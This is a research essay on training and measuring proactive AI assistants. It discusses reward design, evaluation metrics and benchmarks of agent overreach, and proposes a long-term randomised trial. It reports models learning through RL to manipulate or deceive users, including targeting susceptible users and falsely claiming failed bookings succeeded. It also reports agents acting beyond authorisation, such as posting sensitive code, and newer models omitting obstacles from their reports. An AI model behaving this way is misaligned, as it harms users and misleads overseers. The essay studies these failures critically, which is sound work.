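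Even a lack of response is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues count ignoring an offer as feedback, along with accepting it, rejecting it, correcting it or undoing the result. But a traveller who ignores a message at three in the morning is probably asleep, in which case the silence doesn't show whether they wanted what was offered.

### What a model can learn from approval

Training a model only on whether people accept its offers favours offers that are easy to accept. Suppose the traveller would accept 90% of reminders about meetings she already remembers, and each accepted reminder is worth 1 to her in arbitrary units. She would accept only 30% of offers to pursue a refund, but each refund is worth 50. The average refund offer is worth 15 to her and the average reminder 0.9, yet training on acceptance favours the reminder.

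A model can also raise its acceptance rate by changing how it presents an offer, for example by preselecting a seat, and this will look like an improvement in prediction. The model can learn to do this without any concept of persuasion, because training strengthens whatever behavior people approved, and they approve preselected seats more often.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. The scores were based on simulated users' approval. Models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. In a booking exercise, for example, a model could learn to tell a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A user who rates the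 conversation straight away doesn't yet know about the failure.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. Suppose that manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among susceptible users but lowers it from 80% to 30% among the rest. A model that can tell the two groups apart then gets the most approval by manipulating only the susceptible users, however few they are.

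| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulate nobody | 79.4% |
| Manipulate everybody | 31.2% |
| Manipulate only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting raises the average by less than one percentage point, but training can still favour it because the scores don't penalise it. A company that monitored only average approval would see a small improvement. Someone who inspected randomly chosen conversations would also find good behaviour in 98% of them.

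The researchers added more safety training and used another language model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how often that happens in real products. Still, an assistant that adapts to each person has more information than most systems about who is easy to persuade.

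### Rewards for finishing the job

Developers can reward a model for completing its task rather than for gaining approval, but this can teach it to overreach. Suppose a training exercise awards 1 point if the traveller has a seat by morning. Booking immediately succeeds 98% of the time, so it earns 0.98 points on average. Asking first earns only 0.7, because she replies in time on 70% of nights. The assistant would earn the point even for a seat she would have refused, and repeated training would strengthen its habit of booking without permission.

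To train a model to hold back, the developer has to give full credit to an assistant that prepares a traveller's booking, asks for approval, receives no answer and leaves the seat unbooked. That is the right outcome if the traveller hasn't authorized the purchase, though it may look odd in a record of completed tasks.

Training in simulations adds another difficulty because nobody's money is at stake. A model that recognised an exercise could learn to ignore side effects there, and then also ignore them when using a real payment card. Under the new Model Spec, models should treat side effects as real unless instructions explicitly say otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a training run or a test. This rule is at the root level, unlike the general rule on controlling side effects.

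### What each remedy fixes

No single remedy deals with all these problems.

| Remedy | What it helps to correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit costs for interruptions and errors | Too many offers, and actions based on weak guesses | Needs that leave no record |
| Rewards for useful questions | Guessing when an answer would change the decision | Questions that arrive at a bad time |
| Calibrated confidence | Overconfident predictions | Missing evidence about moments of silence |
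| Delayed ratings | False reports of success, and choices people soon regret | Approval from people who have got used to the result |
| Randomized silence | Offers that make no difference | Needs the model didn't detect |
| Permission checks outside the model | Unauthorized actions | Slanted suggestions, and mistakes within what the person allowed |

Tang and colleagues put the costs directly into the quantity the system tries to maximise:

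*r* = *B*(task) + β*B*(long-term) − λ₁*C*(interrupting) − λ₂*C*(asking) − …

Each *B* is a benefit, each *C* is a cost, and β and the λs are their weights. Changing a cost changes the behaviour that training favours. In ProactiveBench, for example, an unwanted offer scores 0. If it scored −2, the model should make an offer only when the chance of need was above 75%, up from 50%. Somebody still has to choose the penalty, and the right penalty for a message at lunchtime is probably wrong for the same message at night.

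Rewarding a model for every question it asks would teach it to ask constantly, which Askell and Carlsmith list as a fault. A better reward is the value of the answer minus the effort of giving it. REVOIR uses a similar calculation to determine whether to ask.

Developers can encourage calibrated confidence by having the model predict a probability and penalising it by the square of its error. If the traveller accepts 70% of a certain kind of offer, a model that predicts 70% gets an average penalty of 0.21, while one that predicts 95% gets about 0.27. Predicting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. But the developer can calculate the penalty only for predictions with a known outcome, so a model could be well calibrated for the offers it made and badly wrong about the ones it didn't.

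A rating given after the trip would catch the false booking, because by then the traveller knows whether she had a seat. Fewer people answer late surveys, though, and waiting slows training. If the delay is too long, her approval may show only that she has adapted. The best time to ask is probably soon after the consequences become clear.

Randomized silence means occasionally withholding, at random, an offer the model would otherwise make, as Instagram did with its daily digests. Developers shouldn't use it for urgent news such as a cancelled flight. It also provides no information about moments when the model would have stayed silent anyway, so developers need a separate way to check those.

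An assistant that decides 240 times an hour whether to help makes 1,920 decisions in an eight-hour day. Each evening, it could ask the person about two randomly chosen moments when it stayed silent. After 30 days it would have 60 answers. If she says she would have wanted help at three of those moments, the estimated rate of missed chances to help is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Combining answers from many users would give a much better estimate, but each user would have to answer two extra questions a day.

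Training changes how likely a model is to overreach, but software outside the model can block an action no matter how confident the model is. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set for their dots and a separate check before a dot acts. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that the dots' unprompted background research is read-only. A dot that guesses wrong at that stage can intrude on someone's privacy but can't take an action such as buying a ticket.

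Training and outside checks work better together. Suppose a well-trained model attempts 2,000 actions a year, and one in every 1,000 is unauthorized. Without a check, it would overreach about twice a year. If a check missed 14% of these attempts, as Yan's prototype did with the tools it should have blocked, one would get through about every three and a half years. This assumes that training and the check fail independently, which may be too optimistic, since an unfamiliar tool could cause both to fail.

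Developers also have to decide what the model should learn when the check blocks it. If training only penalises blocked attempts, the model may learn to ask for permission, but it may also learn to use a tool the check doesn't recognise. The new Model Spec says that models shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. Training can support that rule by rewarding the model for asking, which gives it an alternative to finding another way to book the seat.

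## Measuring whether a model holds back when it should

Developers who train a model to ask before booking need to check that the training worked. Accuracy, the obvious measure, can favour a model that never helps anyone.

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 moments, and people needed help at only 10 of them. An assistant that never speaks is right at the other 990, so its accuracy is 99%. A second assistant helps at 8 of the 10 moments but also steps in at 5% of the others, or about 50 times, so its accuracy is about 95%. The silent assistant scores higher even though it never helps anyone. But the second isn't clearly better, since people would welcome only about one in seven of its interventions.

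The result also depends on how often people need help. If they needed it at half of the 1,000 moments, the same detector would make 400 useful interventions and 25 unwanted ones, so people would welcome 94% of its interventions. Tang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the share of moments when people need help before any other figure. A model can look precise on data like ProactiveBench's, where most training examples were labeled as needing help, and still be a nuisance in everyday life.

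### Better measures

The simplest alternative that Tang and colleagues define is the rate of false interventions:

false interventions per hour = interventions that nobody needed / hours observed

If the assistant checks for needs every 15 seconds, the 1,000 moments cover just over four hours, and 50 unwanted interventions come to 12 an hour. If it checks every ten minutes, the same moments cover about a week, and the unwanted interventions come to about seven a day. The detector's error rate is 5% in both cases, but hardly anyone would put up with 12 unwanted interventions an hour.

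An offer can also be correct but badly timed. To measure this, researchers mark the period in which help with each need would be useful, such as the hours between a cancellation and the sale of the last seat. They then match interventions to the periods they fall in, and count at most one intervention for each need:

timing precision = matched interventions / all interventions

timing recall = matched interventions / all needs

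Suppose the traveller has four needs in a week and her assistant sends ten messages. Two arrive while she can still rebook her flight, one arrives in time for a meeting, and one arrives in time to pay a bill. The other six match none of her needs. The second flight message is a repeat and doesn't count, so timing precision is 30% (three of ten messages) and timing recall is 75% (three of four needs).

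For an assistant that steps in only when it is confident, developers also need to know how much harm it does at a given level of activity. Let *c* be its confidence score, τ the score it needs before it steps in, and *L* the loss that results:

coverage(τ) = P(*c* ≥ τ)

risk(τ) = E[*L* | *c* ≥ τ]

Coverage is the share of opportunities at which the assistant steps in, and risk is the average loss when it does. Suppose one assistant steps in at 10% of opportunities with an average loss of 1, and another at 60% with an average loss of 4. If the second assistant's average loss would be only 0.5 at 10% coverage, it is better than the first at telling safe cases from dangerous ones, and its average loss is higher at 60% because its developer set a lower threshold for stepping in.

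None of these figures shows whether people are better off with the assistant than without it. For that, Tang and colleagues use the net value compared with silence:

Δ*V* = E[*Y*(assistant) − *Y*(silence)] − λ × E[*C*(assistant) − *C*(silence)]

Here *Y* is how well things turn out for the person, *C* is the burden on her, and λ is the weight on that burden. If each of the 8 useful interventions adds 10 and each of the 50 unwanted ones subtracts 1, the net value is +30. If each unwanted one subtracts 2, the net value is −20. It is also −20 if each unwanted one subtracts only 1 but the person would have dealt with five of the eight needs herself, because then only three interventions made a difference.

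Researchers can estimate this value from an older assistant's records if the assistant made some choices at random, as Instagram did with its digests. Suppose it sent a message at night after a random 10% of cancellations. Researchers can count each of those cases ten times to estimate what would happen if a new assistant always sent the message. If the old assistant never sent messages at night, researchers can't learn from its records how people would react to them. The method also becomes unreliable over a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. After three such choices, one person's history could count 1,000 times.

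Estimating the effect of intervening matters because predicting failures accurately doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. Tang and colleagues cite work in which a system could predict failures well and still lower the overall success rate, because its interventions disrupted some tasks that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Overreach during requested tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overreach directly with AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Each task has a request, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user didn't authorize. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there from the user's account. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply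 and then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only task completion would have counted this as a success.

The researchers left the unauthorized actions technically possible, made sure agents could finish without them, and let agents ask a simulated user questions. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

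| Comparison | Overreach |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Unauthorized action was directly harmful / harmless | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task / ordinary pressures | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / didn't | 14.0% / 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance, so these agents didn't reliably hold back more when the stakes were higher. Ordinary pressures caused more overreach than attacks did, so a developer can't solve the problem by defending against attackers alone.

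An agent that does nothing never overreaches, so it helps to look at completion and overreach together. Agents finished the task in 92% of runs, but finished it without overreaching in only about 75% of runs.

The last row of the table shows that the odds of overreach were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user, after adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. This seems to support teaching agents to ask, but it is only an association, because the researchers didn't randomly assign agents to ask. Some tasks may have had more obvious limits, which would both prompt a question and prevent overreach. The simulated user also refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed. Real people are more lenient. In Yan's permission study, participants who reviewed every action approved about 40% of the unrequested ones.

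Overreach could be much less common in everyday use than the benchmark's 19.2%, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and added pressures to overstep. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorized is therefore too strong. But the benchmark can also miss overreach, because it counts only the unauthorized actions on each task's list. Judging errors can't explain most of the 19.2%, since a human reviewer agreed with the AI judge about overreach in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

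Every task also begins with a request, so the benchmark measures whether an agent exceeds an instruction but not whether it stays silent when it has none.

### What a company's own tests add

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four models, overreached in 14% of its runs in two of the frameworks and 19% in the third. When OpenAI tested it on difficult or impossible tasks without its production safeguards, the model went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. So a model's rate of overreach depends heavily on the test and the surrounding software.

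A later model, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond the target in 0% of cases. This is a large improvement, though it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the test had 100 runs, for example, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. In another evaluation, OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean a fall from 20% to 2.2% or from 1% to 0.11%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

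In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the company's newest models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The omissions matter for restraint because a person who doesn't know about an obstacle can't decide what to do about it.

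### Acting without asking, and asking needlessly

Benchmarks count the failures that researchers thought to include. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started from users' own complaints. They searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. Three of these concern how far an agent should go:

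| Failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Doing work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking when the agent should have proceeded | 1.2% |

People complained more than three times as often about a model failing to ask as about it asking a needless question. Complaints don't show how often each failure happens, though, since few people would write a post about one unnecessary question.

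The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read about five of the failures. They rated needless questions among the least serious, at 1.9 out of 5. How often Reddit users reported a failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with the share of survey participants who had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody mentioned it when asked to recall a failure of their own.

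Participants also expected the most serious failures, including taking a consequential step without asking, to be the hardest to notice. A company that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss some of the failures that matter most. None of the 23 categories covers failures to offer help, because all of them concern tasks that people had already delegated.

### Capability and restraint over several days

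Proactivity-Gym, the simulation in which Oh and colleagues tested agents over seven to ten days, has ten scenarios, each with three versions of the user. The versions differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. For example, one might want the agent to make a booking and another only a draft. Later events depend on what the agent has done, and sometimes the right choice is to do nothing because the need has passed.

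Claude Opus 5 did best of the nine models. It scored 65.1 out of 100 for anticipating needs and doing the work, but it put urgent work ahead of competing tasks only 51.7% of the time and matched the user's preferred level of involvement only 52.4% of the time. The other models put urgent work first less than 20% of the time and matched the preferred level of involvement between 39% and 51% of the time. Picking at random among the three levels (preparing, suggesting and acting) would match about a third of the time.

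This helps explain why doing the work well was only weakly correlated with respecting the user's preferred autonomy (*r* = 0.34). More reasoning didn't close the gap here either. As GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort rose from none to the highest setting, its score for the work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while its trust scores levelled off.

Oh and colleagues also had two language models judge how far each user would trust the agent, and their ratings followed the quality of the work much more closely (*r* = 0.70). The judges rated Claude Opus 5's technical competence at 4.6 out of 5, although the agent chose the wrong level of involvement almost half the time. That rating may be fair, because a competent agent can still overstep. But a developer who used the average of such ratings to measure trust would miss much of the overstepping.

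People seem to react more strongly. The 30 participants in the human study read scenarios that included four week-long records of an agent's behaviour. In one, a user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a language review session to her calendar. The agent asks on the second day but adds a session without asking on the fourth. The session causes no conflict, and the agent reports what it did.

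On a five-point scale, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent switched from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when it switched back. When an agent overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start, even though participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

In the calendar example, the agent broke an explicit rule that the user had repeated the day before. People might forgive an overstep more easily if nobody had stated a rule. The study also can't show how long a loss of trust would last in real use, or whether people would stop using the agent.

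### Preferences that models don't use or seek

An assistant can also fail because it ignores what it knows about a person or doesn't notice what information it lacks. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 simulated users whose roughly 2,000 preferences appeared only indirectly, in past conversations and in browsing and order records. Agents handled requests for deliveries, local services and travel. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about 50% of the time on average, but got only 34% of tasks right on all four attempts.

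Some tasks required the agent to ask the user for a missing fact or look it up before acting. Claude models averaged 27.4 out of 100 on these tasks, compared with 46.0 on tasks where they only had to apply the user's preferences. DeepSeek's models had a similar gap (27.8 against 44.1). Better predictions alone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the two families averaged only 51.2 and 52.7 even when the researchers gave them the user's true preferences. DeepSeek's models often chose a popular or highly rated option over one that suited the user. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

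Some preferences don't appear in any record, so an assistant has to ask about them, ideally before it needs the answer. While booking an ordinary flight, the traveller's assistant could ask what to do if an airline ever cancels her flight overnight. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested whether agents ask such questions. They gave 20 simulated users 284 standing preferences in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which the users never volunteered. Eight models first helped with everyday tasks, during which they could ask the user anything. The user then went offline, and the model had to handle new tasks that each depended on one of the preferences.

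| Condition | Later tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 15.0–23.7% |
| Told that it could ask about lasting preferences | 13.3–32.0% |
| Told to ask one such question per session | 18.2–32.1% |
| Given the relevant preference | 82.5–96.7% |

The models could nearly always act on a preference once they had it, but they seldom uncovered it. Six of the eight asked at most one question in every seven sessions, even after the researchers told them they could ask. When the researchers required a question in every session, no more than about 10% of any model's questions uncovered a hidden preference.

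That last figure makes the questions look worse than they were. Wu and colleagues chose preferences that go against what a helpful agent would normally assume, and they wrote the everyday tasks without reference to them. A sensible question also counted as a miss if the simulated user had no hidden preference on that subject, whereas a real person would probably have given a useful answer. But the test's difficulty doesn't explain why most of the models hardly asked at all.

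### Almost no evidence about long-term effects

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users. Tang and colleagues compared 13 representative benchmarks and studies of proactive assistance, and the pattern is the same:

| Setting | Studies | Compared conditions or policies | Measured outcomes for people | Followed individuals over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cases | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
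| Replays of recorded activity | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated interaction | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Short study with people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyday use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short study involved 12 people for about an hour each. The study of everyday use covered 1,508 students' use of a classroom assistant over a semester. To protect the students' privacy, the researchers didn't link questions to individual students, so they could see how a session went but not whether any student learned more or came to rely on the assistant.

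Tang and colleagues point out that their table describes only these 13 studies and not the whole field. Some notification trials followed people for as long as a year, but they tested notifications, not actions such as rebooking a flight. Results across the benchmarks are consistent enough to show that models often overstep and often fail to ask, at least in tests that give them the opportunity. The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about how living with a proactive assistant affects a person's time, money, trust or preferences.

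### A trial that could fill the gap

Tang and colleagues suggest randomising an assistant's decisions in real use, where safe and ethical, and measuring benefits that people endorse. Such a trial could recruit 3,200 adults who already use an assistant and follow them for six months.

For the first two weeks, every participant's assistant would only respond to requests. Participants would set their permissions and say what help they would welcome without having to ask. They would also make a series of everyday choices, such as between an early and a late flight, with no option preselected. The researchers would then randomly give half of them an assistant that can act without being asked, while the rest would keep the original one.

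In the proactive group, the software would also randomise how the assistant responded to each need it predicted. It would choose between silence, a question and a suggestion, and record the probability of each. It would add acting as a fourth option only if the person had already authorised that kind of action and could undo it.

The trial needs both kinds of randomisation. Comparing moments measures the effect of one message over the next few hours, but not the effect of six months of messages, because a silent moment in March comes after all the suggestions in January and February. Measuring the longer effect requires a comparison with the group whose assistant waits.

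| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Net value | Benefits that people confirm a few days later, minus the time and money lost to interruptions and mistakes |
| Missed needs | A brief evening question about two random moments when the assistant stayed silent |
| Overreach | Reviewers compare logs of the assistant's actions with the person's permissions |
| Preference shift | Similar choices without the assistant's help after three months, after six, and a month after its unasked help ends |
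| Endorsement | People see how their choices have changed and say whether they are glad of it |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. With 1,600 in each, it could detect a preference shift of 0.1 standard deviations. If half of them dropped out, as happened in the 28-day ChatGPT study, the smallest shift it could detect would be 0.14. Eight weeks of covert persuasion produced an effect of 0.034, which would take about 14,000 people in each group to detect. If a trial with 1,600 in each group found no difference, that would therefore rule out a large shift but not a small one.

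Researchers could randomly invite some participants to switch on a feature such as automatic rebooking of refundable fares. They would randomize the invitation because they can't randomize permission, which only the participant can give. Suppose the invitation raises use of the feature from 20% to 50% and saves the people invited an average of 3 minutes a week. The estimated average saving for those who switched it on because of the invitation is 10 minutes a week (3/0.3), provided the invitation saved time only by getting people to use the feature.

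The researchers must also never randomly assign participants to experience overreach. It would be wrong to make an assistant spend a participant's money without her permission in order to measure how much trust she loses, even if she were refunded. The trial could count accidental overreach, but this would give only weak evidence about its effects, because people who experience it may differ in other ways from people who don't.

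Both groups should receive urgent news, such as a flight cancellation, immediately. The experiment should exclude medical decisions, irreversible purchases and messages to other people. Participants would need a spending cap, an undo button, a way to switch off unasked help at any time, and compensation for mistakes. An independent committee should review cases of overreach every week and be able to stop the trial. Because the company earns more if people keep using the assistant, outside researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, hold the data and have the right to report the results.

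The company would also probably want to replace the model before the six-month trial ended. The researchers could keep the same model throughout, but their results might then describe a product that nobody still used. It would be better to update both groups on the same day, which keeps the comparison fair but makes it harder to tell which version caused a result.
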